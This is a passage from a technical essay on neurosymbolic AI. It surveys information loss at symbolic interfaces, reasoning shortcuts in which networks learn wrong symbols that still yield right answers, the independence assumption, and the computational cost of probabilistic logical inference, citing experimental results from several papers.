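Another objection is that information is lost when a network hands its results to a symbolic program. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with a traffic light, which reduces the speeds of the cars, the weather and the movements of pedestrians to one of three colors. This makes the driver's decision easy, but reasoning about "green" cannot recover what the color leaves out. Self-driving cars that tracked everything at the intersection could work out directly whether it was safe to cross. The paper generalizes this into a trade-off in which a model that keeps more detail about the world needs less explicit reasoning.

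Digit addition shows how the loss can produce a wrong answer. Suppose the same person wrote both digits, and a network can tell that they are either two 1s or two 7s, with equal probability. The sum must be 2 or 14. Now suppose the network can only pass on separate probabilities for each digit, and a program like the one in DeepProbLog treats them as independent:

| Sum | What the network could infer | What the program calculates |
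|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 0% | 50% |
| 14 | 50% | 25% |

The program adds correctly but returns the one sum in the table that can't be right. A better interface could pass on the joint probabilities of the two digits, but a programmer would have to know in advance that those probabilities mattered.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to avoid symbols for a related reason. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun calls search "absolutely crucial" for solving new problems and criticizes pure language models for not searching. But he thinks the search should happen in a continuous space of learned representations rather than in words or other tokens. A network would learn to predict how actions change the world, and the system would then look for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal.

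LeCun proposes planning in a continuous space, without symbols, so his position is not support for hybrids. Marcus's *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* nevertheless celebrates his move to a company working on reasoning and world models as a complete reversal. LeCun has also called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. That is too strong if it means that a network can't learn through logic, because networks in DeepProbLog do.

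LeCun's own account of science also weakens the general claim that losing information is bad. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position and speed of every molecule, and LeCun thinks finding such abstractions is at the root of intelligence. So the problem with a symbolic interface is that people often fix it in advance and may leave out something important. A coding agent can reduce this problem by looking at an image again or rewriting its program if the first answer makes no sense. The problem mostly disappears in pure mathematics, because a correct formal statement contains everything that matters for the proof.

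People will still need symbols to supervise AI systems, as *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* emphasizes. A regulator, for instance, can't write a law about a network's weights. This is a reason to check a general model against symbolic rules, but not to make it reason with them internally.

### The effort of building two systems

Brown gave a more practical reason for preferring general methods. Before the IMO project, Brown had spent years on systems for poker and for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. AI was now advancing so quickly that another single-purpose system no longer seemed worth the time. OpenAI's core IMO team had three people, and the final push took about two months, although it relied on infrastructure and models that many others had built. The methods were also useful for OpenAI's other products.

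Hardware favors neural networks as well. Training a network mostly involves repeating the same simple operations on huge arrays of numbers, which graphics processors do well. They are less suited to running a logic engine, which may follow a different path for every problem. Scientific American notes that hybrids might need new chip designs to run efficiently. A company that has spent billions on graphics processors has good reason to choose methods that run well on them.

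These arguments are much stronger against tight coupling than against loose coupling, which needs little integration work. Lean, for example, already exists and runs on ordinary processors.

### Foundation models in place of specially trained networks

Some researchers who work on hybrids have also concluded that training networks through logic is the wrong approach. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue that the difficulties of this training have limited it to simplistic problems. The main difficulty is that the network normally gets no direct labels for its symbols. Stein and colleagues would replace the specially trained network with a foundation model, a large model that already has broad training. The model identifies the symbols when prompted, and an ordinary program reasons about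 them. For example, the model lists the digits in an image and the program adds them.

Stein and colleagues compared the two approaches on five tasks that researchers often use to test hybrids. Scallop and a similar system, ISED, represented the trained approach. The foundation models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, received no extra training. The table shows the best result from each approach.

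| Task | More accurate approach | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | Trained network | 11 |
| Evaluating handwritten arithmetic | Trained network | 25 |
| Inferring family relationships from text | Foundation model | 39 |
| Identifying plants from their leaves | Trained network | 31 |
| Answering questions about objects in an image | Foundation model | 15 |

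The trained networks did better in three of the five comparisons, which seems to weaken the argument. Stein and colleagues reply that the gap generally narrowed as the foundation models got larger, and that some of the trained networks' success was misleading.

In one test, adding a small amount of random noise to the images cut the trained approach's accuracy on handwritten arithmetic by 21 points and the foundation model's by 6. On leaves, the drops were 11 and 6 points. Stein and colleagues conclude that the trained networks had overfitted their datasets.

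They also checked whether Scallop had identified the symbols correctly in the examples that it got right and Gemini got wrong. It had in 16% of these examples for leaves, 14% for objects and none for family relationships. In one family example, the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer from the correct facts. Gemini identified the facts correctly but still got the answer wrong. Scallop's network supplied a false fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which happened to give the right answer.

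The program identified a plant from the edge, shape and texture of its leaves. When Stein and colleagues showed people the images, most disagreed with Scallop's network about the edge and the shape. They agreed so little with one another about texture that it probably can't be judged reliably from the pictures. The network had apparently learned to give whatever descriptions led the program to the right plant.

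The evidence is weaker for handwriting, where Stein and colleagues don't report how often the symbols were correct. In one example, Gemini read an ambiguous digit as 1, while Scallop's network correctly read it as 2. Stein and colleagues suggest that the network might have memorized the image, but it could also have become better at reading untidy handwriting. Small differences in accuracy also add up over several digits. A system that reads 99% of digits correctly will get all five right about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for one that reads 96.5% correctly. An 11-point lead on the sums could therefore come from a lead of only 2.5 points on single digits.

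The foundation models in this test are now old, and better ones have probably closed some of the gap. Stein and colleagues still see a place for training in two cases. For specialized fields that barely appear in a foundation model's training data, they recommend fine-tuning an existing model. The other case is devices that can only run a small network.

Stein and colleagues still keep the symbolic program because exact calculation is more reliable than a network's approximation, and because users can inspect the symbols to find out where an answer went wrong. But a person still has to write the program and decide which symbols to extract. In 2025, ChatGPT could already write and run correct code for a simple statistical calculation, but it wrote the wrong program when Stein and colleagues asked it about the objects in an image.

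## Whether correct answers teach a network the correct symbols

The network that misdescribed the edges and shapes of leaves, but still led its program to the right plants, had learned what researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Its answers were right and its symbols were wrong. Shortcuts are a serious problem for tight coupling, because much of its appeal is that a network can learn symbols without anyone labelling them. (Networks that write proofs struggle with sparse rewards instead, since every symbol in a Lean proof already has a fixed meaning.)

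### How wrong symbols give right answers

The simplest case uses pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The only label for each pair is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right, because flipping both digits doesn't change whether they differ. Collecting more pairs won't rule out the flipped reading, since it fits those too.

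For a general definition, let $g$ be the true symbols in an input, $\beta$ the program that turns symbols into an answer, and $\alpha$ a mapping from the true symbols to the ones that the network reports. The mapping is a reasoning shortcut if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \;\text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data, but } \alpha(g) \neq g \;\text{ for some } g$$

In the XOR example, $\alpha$ turns (1,0) into (0,1), and $\beta$ returns 1 for both.

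*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) was the first in-depth analysis of shortcuts. The name comes from an earlier paper on training a network on one task after another. The 2023 definition also covers networks that divide their probability among several mappings. Marconato and Teso's *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, a short paper from the same year, linked shortcuts to the optima of the loss function. The loss is already as low as it can go at these points, so further training does not push the network to change its symbols.

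With weaker labels, the network may not have to read the images at all. Marra and colleagues describe a version of digit addition in which each example has three images, and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third, whose value is not given. A network can satisfy this by classifying every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

The 2023 analysis also gives a more worrying example, a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. An ambulance, however, may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If someone reused the network in an ambulance, it would classify pedestrians as red lights, and the ambulance would not stop for them in an emergency.

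*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shortcut does no harm if only the answers matter and the task stays the same. It does harm when someone relies on the symbols themselves, for example by reusing them with new rules. Explanations also become unreliable, since the car would report that it had stopped for a red light on a street without one. Formal verification fails too, because a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true doesn't guarantee that it stops for pedestrians if the symbol means something else.

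### How often networks learn shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues tested three methods on digit addition, with every pair of digits in the training set. For each method, they collected 30 networks that fitted the data almost perfectly. When the networks could process the two images together, 97% of those trained with DeepProbLog learned a shortcut, as did 83% with semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. None of the networks learned a shortcut when their design forced them to read each image separately.

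The difference comes from how many mappings each design allows. A network that processes two images together can label a 1 and a 2 as 0 and 3, and make a different substitution for every other pair. For the 100 pairs of digits, more than $10^{78}$ mappings get every sum right. If one network reads each image separately, it must give a 3 the same label wherever it appears. It must then read 3 correctly, because otherwise two 3s would not add up to 6. This is why the digit reader in the original DeepProbLog experiments could learn the correct digits. Reading images separately doesn't help with XOR on two digits, because swapping 0 and 1 in both images leaves the answer unchanged.

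Correct answers also stop being enough to teach a network the correct symbols if the training data leave out too many pairs. Suppose the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set rules out every wrong reading.

In a larger test of this kind, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed and false detections. The three methods scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits.

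Shortcuts also seem to occur with real images. BDD-OIA contains dashcam scenes with 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as whether an obstacle is on the road. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the driving decisions but 39.4 on the symbols. Some of the symbol errors are probably ordinary mistakes, since the scenes are hard to read. But for certain decisions the network output the same combination of symbols whatever the scene contained, which looks more like a shortcut.

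### Checking a task before training

Ideally, developers would find out before training whether a task allows shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a solver the rules and use it to check whether any unintended mapping also satisfies them.

Suppose four kinds of image should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and each kind must get a different digit. Two rules require the first and fourth digits to add up to 3, and the second and third to add up to 3. Eight mappings satisfy both rules, and seven of them are shortcuts. Labelling the second kind as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two mappings. Labelling the first kind as 0 then leaves only the correct mapping.

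Checking that no two symbols can trade places isn't enough. If the rules only require each of three digits to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2, then swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but (0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) all satisfy the rules.

Takemura and colleagues proved three results about how hard these questions are:

- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One wrong mapping that satisfies the rules is enough to show that a task isn't free of them, and a computer can check such a mapping quickly. Showing that there are none is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.
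- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. This is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.
- Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A repair here means choosing from a list of extra constraints, each of which fixes the meaning of one or more symbols.

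No known method is fast on every problem of these kinds. The first two results apply to mappings in which each symbol stands for exactly one kind of input, and all three describe the worst case. In practice, the solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. It reached that limit on BDD-OIA. (The full set of driving scenes may allow fewer, because the researchers used only a handful of made-up examples for this task.)

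One extra constraint was enough to correct the symbols for XOR, and two were enough for the task with even and odd digits. BDD-OIA needed 21, as many as the network has outputs, which amounted to specifying the meaning of every symbol by hand.

### Independent outputs and uncertainty

If the labels can't determine which reading is correct, the network's probabilities should reflect that uncertainty. For two different digits in the XOR task, it should assign a probability of 0.5 to (1,0) and 0.5 to (0,1). Developers would then know not to trust the symbols and could ask someone to label a few images. But most hybrids give each symbol its own probability and treat the symbols as independent, so they can't represent this distribution.

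Let $p$ be the probability that the first digit is 1, and $q$ the probability that the second is 1. With independent outputs, the four combinations get

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| (1,0) | $p(1-q)$ |
| (0,1) | $(1-p)q$ |
| (1,1) | $pq$ |
| (0,0) | $(1-p)(1-q)$ |

Since the digits differ, (1,1) should have probability zero, so either $p$ or $q$ must be zero. But if $p = 0$, (1,0) also gets zero, and if $q = 0$, (0,1) does. Setting both to 0.5 makes (0,1) and (1,0) equally likely, but it gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, so the predicted label is no better than a guess.

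Training therefore pushes the network toward one reading or the other. The probability of the correct label is $P = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $1 - 2q$. At $p = q = 0.5$ the slope is zero. If $q$ falls to 0.4, the slope becomes 0.2 and training raises $p$, which pushes $q$ further down. Small random differences at the start therefore determine which reading the network learns. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained 20 networks on this task in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. All 20 learned to predict the labels, but 11 had the digits backwards.

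They also proved that independent outputs can represent this kind of doubt only in very limited cases, mainly when the labels fix some symbols and leave the others completely free. For example, if the label is simply the first digit, the network can be certain about the first digit and undecided about the second. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that hybrids need outputs that can depend on each other. A network with a separate output for each of the four combinations did learn to split its probability evenly between (1,0) and (0,1), but only when trained with a different loss, which rewarded it for spreading probability over every combination that fits the label.

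The more flexible network did worse on a second task, in which the label showed only whether both digits were 1. This task has no shortcuts, and the network with independent outputs read 99.9% of the digits correctly. The network with four outputs read 69% correctly with the usual loss and 76% with the new one. A third design, which predicts the second digit given the first, reached 89% with the new loss and still represented much of the uncertainty about XOR.

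Criticism of the independence assumption began with *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024), which proved that the assumption biases networks toward overconfidence and makes the loss harder to minimize. Faronius and Dos Martires objected that the setting used in the proof was not typical of hybrid systems. According to the 2025 paper, they based this objection on a task that has no shortcuts.

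Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice. DeepProbLog starts from independent random facts, but its rules can create dependence. A programmer could add a hidden coin toss, with heads giving (1,0) and tails giving (0,1), and the program would then represent the uncertainty exactly. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that such extra facts solve the problem, but observe that the programs in shared benchmarks don't include them. So the two groups disagree little about the mathematics, and the criticism applies to most hybrids as people build them but isn't a limit on what hybrids can do.

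### Weak gradients from graded logic

Even when only one reading fits the labels, gradient descent may not find it. Logic with degrees of truth is especially prone to this, and much depends on the formula for "and". Suppose a rule has three conditions, with truth values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2:

| Version of "and" | Value | Slopes for the three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest value | 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 |
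| Product | 0.144 | 0.16, 0.18, 0.72 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Taking the smallest value gives a training signal to one condition and none to the others. With three conditions, the Łukasiewicz version subtracts 2 from their sum and replaces negative results with zero. If the sum is 1.9, the result is zero and stays there after a small improvement in any condition.

Multiplying the values of a rule's conditions gives every condition a nonzero slope to learn from, but the slopes shrink as the rule gets longer. With 20 conditions at 0.5 each, every slope is about 0.000002. Taking the logarithm of the product, as in DeepProbLog's loss, solves this particular problem because each slope becomes 1/0.5 = 2.

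Taking the largest value has the same drawback as taking the smallest. Rocktäschel and Riedel's provers use both, so each example corrects a single match in a single proof. If the highest-scoring proof at the start of training is a bad one, training still strengthens it.

Graded logic can also create solutions that don't exist in ordinary logic. In the Łukasiewicz version, the value of "A or B" is the sum of the two values, up to a maximum of 1. If A and B are both 0.5, then "A or B" is fully true, and so is "not A or not B". Together these statements mean that exactly one of A and B is true, so a network that outputs 0.5 for every image satisfies the rule without having learned anything. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that probabilistic logic doesn't have this problem. They also describe Logic Tensor Networks as more likely to get stuck in local minima, where every small change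 makes the loss worse but a better solution exists elsewhere.

SATNet, a trainable layer from 2019 that works like a solver, had the harder task of learning the rules as well as the symbols. It appeared to learn Sudoku from pictures of puzzles. In 2020, Chang, Flokas and Lipson found that its training labels had revealed which digit each picture showed, so it had learned the rules from digits that people had, in effect, already identified. Without the leaked labels, the original system solved none of the test puzzles.

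### Training around a solver

Several methods avoid these gradients by never differentiating the logic. They use an ordinary solver or reasoning engine to work out what the network should have output, and then train the network on that answer.

Abductive learning most directly turns correct answers into training labels for symbols. Suppose the network reads two images as 1 and 3, but the label for their sum is 3. The system finds the closest pair of digits that fits the sum and uses them as training labels. Both 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 require changing one digit, so the choice depends on how the developer measures closeness. If the network was sure about the 1 and unsure about the 3, a measure that accounts for confidence will choose 1 + 2. Marconato and colleagues report that a suitable measure can reduce the risk of shortcuts, but nothing guarantees that the system picks the true digits.

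Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE) suits problems in which a solver searches for the best solution. In one benchmark, a network takes a map from the game Warcraft and estimates the cost of crossing each cell, and a solver finds the lowest-cost path. The only label is the correct path. I-MLE adds random noise to the network's scores, calls the solver repeatedly and uses the differences between its solutions to estimate how the scores should change. If the solver's path keeps crossing a swamp that the correct path avoids, the swamp's estimated cost has to rise. The labels still don't determine the costs completely, since doubling every cost leaves the lowest-cost path unchanged.

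EM-NeSy keeps all the possible explanations of a correct answer instead of choosing one, and trains the network on each symbol's share of that answer's probability. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, tested this on sums of two four-digit numbers. With the full shares, the system got 92.5% of the sums right. When it trained only on the most probable explanation, the average fell to 33.4% and results varied hugely between runs. Training on one explanation can turn an early misreading into the label the network learns from, and abductive learning runs a similar risk.

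With exact shares, EM-NeSy takes less time and memory than training through the logic. Seibt and colleagues cut training time for 15-digit numbers from 7.9 minutes to 2.0 with about the same accuracy, and peak memory for 100-digit numbers from 91 gigabytes to 36.

Approximate shares gave mixed results. On small Warcraft maps, EM-NeSy found 98.8% of the paths, compared with 95.3% for I-MLE. On large maps, EM-NeSy averaged 69.6% and varied widely between runs, while I-MLE reached 93.4%. Another task was to judge whether a grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku. The best version of EM-NeSy got 90% of 4×4 grids right, but only 53% of 9×9 grids, where random guessing would get 50%.

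None of these methods removes shortcuts by itself. The Sudoku test shows why. Renaming the digits never changes whether a grid is valid, so a network could judge every grid correctly with any of the 362,880 ways of assigning nine digits to nine symbols, including those that get every digit wrong.

### What the remedies achieve

The obvious remedy is to label some of the symbols. Marconato and colleagues tried this on the task with 16 pairs of even or odd digits, along with two remedies that need no extra labels. An entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the digits equally often. Reconstruction trains a second network to redraw each image from the first network's output, which discourages the first network from giving two different digits the same name. The table shows F1 scores for the digits.

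| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Labels alone helped surprisingly little. This can happen when they cover only some of the digits, because the network can still swap the others. The entropy penalty and reconstruction have a similar weakness, since a network that swaps two digits still uses every digit name and distinguishes the images. Combinations of these measures worked well for two of the three methods. Semantic loss did worse, probably because a separate part of its network predicts the sum and can compensate for misread digits.

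Training on a second task can work better than any of these. The sum and product of two digits together determine the digits, apart from their order. When Marconato and colleagues trained networks to predict both, on a small set of digits, all three methods scored above 98 on the digits, compared with close to zero when trained on sums alone. But it is hard to think of a second task that would do the same for pedestrians and red lights.

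On BDD-OIA, labelling the symbols raised DeepProbLog's score for them from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score for driving decisions from 71.4 to 68.2. A network that learned only from the symbol labels, with the logic added afterwards, scored 60.3 on the symbols and 64.8 on the decisions. So training through the logic improved the decisions a little and the symbols hardly at all. The labels were part of the problem, because annotators had marked the symbols needed for a left turn as absent in many scenes, and the network learned to do the same.

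Pretrained models offer a cheaper source of labels. A model that has learned from captions what a pedestrian looks like should be much less likely to confuse pedestrians with red lights just because the driving rules allow it. The foundation models in Stein and colleagues' comparison were often less accurate than specially trained networks, but they didn't have to infer what the symbols meant. Marconato and colleagues warn that foundation models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts, and Marra and colleagues warn that systems built on their labels may inherit such errors. These errors are easier to deal with than shortcuts, though, because they usually produce some wrong answers that developers can notice.

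Developers without labels can train several networks from different random starting points and compare their symbols. If the networks give the same answers but disagree about the symbols, the task has a shortcut, and the images they disagree on are the most worth labelling. In the XOR task, one labelled digit rules out the flip. For driving scenes, someone may still have to label examples of every symbol, even though training through the logic was supposed to avoid that work.

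## How much symbolic inference and proof search cost

Training a network through logic can take too much computation to be practical, even when the network learns the right symbols. In the digit example, the engine had to add up the probabilities of all four ways to make 3, but longer numbers have far more combinations. The network's probabilities also change whenever training adjusts its weights, so the engine has to repeat the calculation for every example at every step. Proof search needs to find only one proof, but it may have to go through a huge number of dead ends first.

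### Why exact inference is hard

*EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (Verreet, De Smet and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving car that should brake if there is a pedestrian, if there is a red light, or if it is driving fast near a crosswalk. The rule has four yes-or-no symbols (pedestrian, red light, driving slowly, crosswalk), which give 16 combinations, and the car should brake in 13 of them.

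If the network gives every symbol a probability of 0.5, each combination has a probability of 1/16, and weighted model counting gives 13/16 for braking. Multiplying by 16 gives 13, the number of combinations that satisfy the rule. The same method works for any logical formula, so a program that calculates these probabilities exactly can also count the formula's solutions. Exact weighted model counting is therefore #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting reasoning shortcuts. SAT solving is easier because the solver can stop at the first solution.

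Digit addition shows how fast the problem can grow. Two numbers with $N$ digits each have $10^{2N}$ possible digit assignments, which is 100 for $N=1$ and 100 million for $N=4$. A computer that processes a million assignments per second would need 100 seconds for one training example with four-digit numbers and more than 300 years for one with eight-digit numbers.

But people don't add long numbers this way. They work column by column and carry, and an engine can do the same with probabilities. Take an example from Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, in which the images show 28 and 35 and the only label is 63. Either the units add up to 3 and the tens to 6, or the units add up to 13, which carries 1, and the tens add up to 5:

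$$P(63) = P(\text{units}=3)\,P(\text{tens}=6) + P(\text{units}=13)\,P(\text{tens}=5)$$

If the network's digit probabilities are 0.05 and 0.2 for the first pair and 0.6 and 0.7 for the second, the answer is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.43. Each column has 100 pairs of digits and at most two possible incoming carries. Four columns therefore need at most 800 small calculations instead of 100 million, and each further column adds at most 200.

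This works because the columns on the right affect those on the left only through the carry. Seibt and colleagues' tests of EM-NeSy included exact training on 100-digit numbers, which have $10^{200}$ digit assignments, too many for their engine to have listed. A Sudoku grid has no equally simple summary, because every cell restricts the others in its row, column and block.

### Circuits and rules with many objects

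An engine can look for shortcuts automatically by compiling the rules into an arithmetic circuit, as DeepProbLog does. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) explains the method, whose basic idea is to replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication. Applying this directly to the braking rule gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, which can't be a probability. The total is too high because it counts some cases twice, such as a pedestrian at a red light.

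The compiler therefore has to rewrite the rule so that no two alternatives can be true together. It must also make sure that parts joined by "and" have no symbols in common. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the probabilities of a pedestrian, a red light, driving slowly and a crosswalk, the result is

$$p_1 + (1-p_1)\,p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\,p_4$$

With every probability at 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 13/16, as before.

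Evaluating a finished circuit takes time proportional to its size, and training can reuse the circuit with new probabilities at every step. Building the circuit is the hard part, because the compiler separates overlapping cases by splitting on one symbol after another, and each split can double the number of cases. Branches can share part of the circuit when they leave the same problem to solve, as they do when they produce the same carry. The circuit grows exponentially if few branches can share.

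Maene and colleagues' circuits for digit addition had 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. A column-by-column method can compute the probability of every possible sum of two three-digit numbers with about 7,000 additions and multiplications, so the compiler apparently did not achieve most of this saving.

Rules with variables add to the problem, because an engine may have to substitute every object for each variable, a step called grounding, before it can compile anything. A rule with $k$ variables has $n^k$ ground copies for $n$ objects, so the grandparent rule, which has three variables, has 1,000 copies for ten people and a billion for 1,000 people.

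Prolog's backward search reduces the work by considering only the copies that could help answer the question. But for some questions, that includes nearly all of them. Valentin and colleagues tested programs on computing the probability that a path connects two points when each link exists with some probability. Seven points have 49 possible links, so there are $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion, possible networks. ProbLog, the engine behind DeepProbLog, ran out of time at seven points.

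### Faster circuits, samples and bounds

KLay runs the same circuit faster without changing the answer. Most frameworks evaluated circuits one node at a time, often on a CPU, and earlier researchers had concluded that circuits were too sparse to run well on GPUs. KLay sorts the nodes into layers, each of which depends only on the layer before, so a GPU can compute a whole layer at once.

For a circuit with over a million nodes that finds paths on Warcraft maps, KLay cut the time for a batch of 128 examples from 11.5 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds, a speedup of about 7,000 times. The neural network itself took longer, at 2.8 milliseconds. On 4×4 Sudoku, which has a much smaller circuit, the speedup was about 38 times. So the poor fit between logic and graphics processors is partly a software problem. But KLay can only speed up a circuit that the compiler has already built.

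Verreet and colleagues' method, EXAL, avoids building the circuit by sampling explanations. A randomized solver finds some of the explanations for a label, and training gives more weight to those to which the network assigns higher probability. If the car braked, the samples might be "there was a red light" and "there was a pedestrian on a crosswalk". The total probability of the samples is a lower bound on the true probability of braking, and sampling explanations for not braking gives an upper bound.

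On sums of two 15-digit numbers, EXAL trained in 199 minutes and got 73.3% right. A-NeSI, an earlier approximate method, took 1,980 minutes and got 75.9%. Reading each digit with 99% accuracy would give the right sum 74% of the time, so neither method lost much accuracy by approximating. The main drawback of sampling is that even one explanation can be hard to find. If only one of very many explanations would help train the network, the solver will probably miss it.

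A-NeSI trains a second neural network to imitate the logical inference, using training examples generated by the symbolic program. Once trained, this network takes about the same time however long the numbers are. But training is slow and needs careful tuning, and there is no bound on how far the network's estimates can be from the true probabilities.

Valentin and colleagues' DPNL, published in October 2026, assigns one symbol at a time and checks whether the answer is already settled. If it has assigned 1 to both units digits and the label is 63, no tens digits can produce that sum, so it rejects all 100 pairs of tens digits at once. A version that can stop early keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the label. In the example above, rejecting every pair of units digits whose sum doesn't end in 3 lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.65. Confirming the cases with a carry raises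 the lower bound from 0 to 0.42, close to the true value of 0.43.

The table shows how many seconds symbolic reasoning took per training example in Valentin and colleagues' tests. The A-NeSI figures are for its simplest version.

| Digits in each number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.48 | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 0.03 | 0.48 | 6.13 | Timed out |
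| DPNL, stopped early | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| A-NeSI | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With four-digit numbers, stopping early made DPNL 23 times faster and left its accuracy at 83%. A-NeSI reached at most 66% with similarly short training, although its developers had reported about 93% after much longer training. With eight-digit numbers, DPNL averaged 72% and A-NeSI 70%, but the standard deviation across runs was 26 percentage points for DPNL and only two or three for A-NeSI.

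The time for exact DPNL still rises 13- to 16-fold with each extra digit. The search rejects bad branches early, but it doesn't merge branches that produce the same carry. Stopping the search early can make accuracy collapse suddenly. When judging 4×4 Sudoku grids, the system got 82% right with a limit of 0.07 seconds per example, but with 0.06 seconds it got 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

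Pseudo-likelihood training changes the question. Instead of the probability of a whole solution $y$, it uses the probability of each value given all the others:

$$\log P(y) \;\text{ becomes }\; \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid \text{all the other values})$$

For a 9×9 Sudoku, the exact version has to compare the solution with $9^{81}$ ways of filling the grid, while the replacement compares nine digits in each of 81 cells, or 729 values. The replacement needs complete solutions for training, so unlike DeepProbLog it can't learn from a final answer alone. A solver still has to find a complete solution when someone uses the system. Marra and colleagues give no speed-up figure for this method, but they report that it has made training possible on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids.

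### A chip for symbolic reasoning

Another option is to build new hardware. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured six hybrids, including AlphaGeometry, and found that the symbolic and probabilistic parts took 35% to 64% of the running time. Logic operations used only about 15% of the graphics processor's computing capacity, compared with 97% for matrix multiplication. Ctrl-G, one of the six, fills gaps in a text while obeying fixed constraints, and took over five minutes per task on a desktop graphics processor.

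Wan and colleagues designed a small co-processor for this work. In simulation, it was 12 times as fast as an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, and about 50 times as fast as the Orin NX, a small processor used in robots. It was only 1.6 times as fast as the A100, a data-centre processor, but 268 times as energy-efficient. The design therefore looks much more useful for robots and other low-power devices than for data centres.

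Wan and colleagues also argue that hybrids are more accurate than language models of similar size, and that small hybrids can match much larger closed models. The comparison is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because their discussion doesn't name the competing models and LLaMA-7B, which they used inside two of the hybrids, dates from 2023. General language models have since reached gold-medal level at the IMO. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the logical parts slow down more than language models do as tasks get harder, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

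### Whether hard inference rules out large hybrids

Marra and colleagues rightly reject the claim that hybrids can't scale because exact inference is intractable. #P-hardness describes the worst case, and some problems are much easier. For example, adding column by column with a carry makes a sum with $10^{200}$ possible digit assignments manageable. The difficulty also comes from the problem itself, so an ordinary network that predicts the answer directly still faces it and, like A-NeSI, approximates the answer.

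There is much less evidence that hybrids do scale. Carrying helps with addition because people already know how to add, and Valentin and colleagues got their best results on the path problem by writing a special check for it by hand. Without such shortcuts, the results are worse. On 9×9 Sudoku grids, exact DPNL timed out, and the version that stops early judged 76% of them correctly even though it started with a trained digit reader. EM-NeSy also lost much of its accuracy on large Warcraft maps when it used approximation. Protein design is the best counterexample, but its training method depends on complete examples.

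Dhayalkar, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, also warns that the compromises needed for speed may erode the interpretability and control that made people want logic. How much this matters depends on the use. Marra and colleagues point out that training can often rely on an approximate signal that takes little computing, whereas certifying a system's outputs may require stronger guarantees and much more computing. With bounds like DPNL's, a developer who needs the probability of a forbidden output to be below 1% can stop as soon as the upper bound falls below 1%, without calculating the exact figure. The result is still only as reliable as the network's probabilities.

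### What proof search costs

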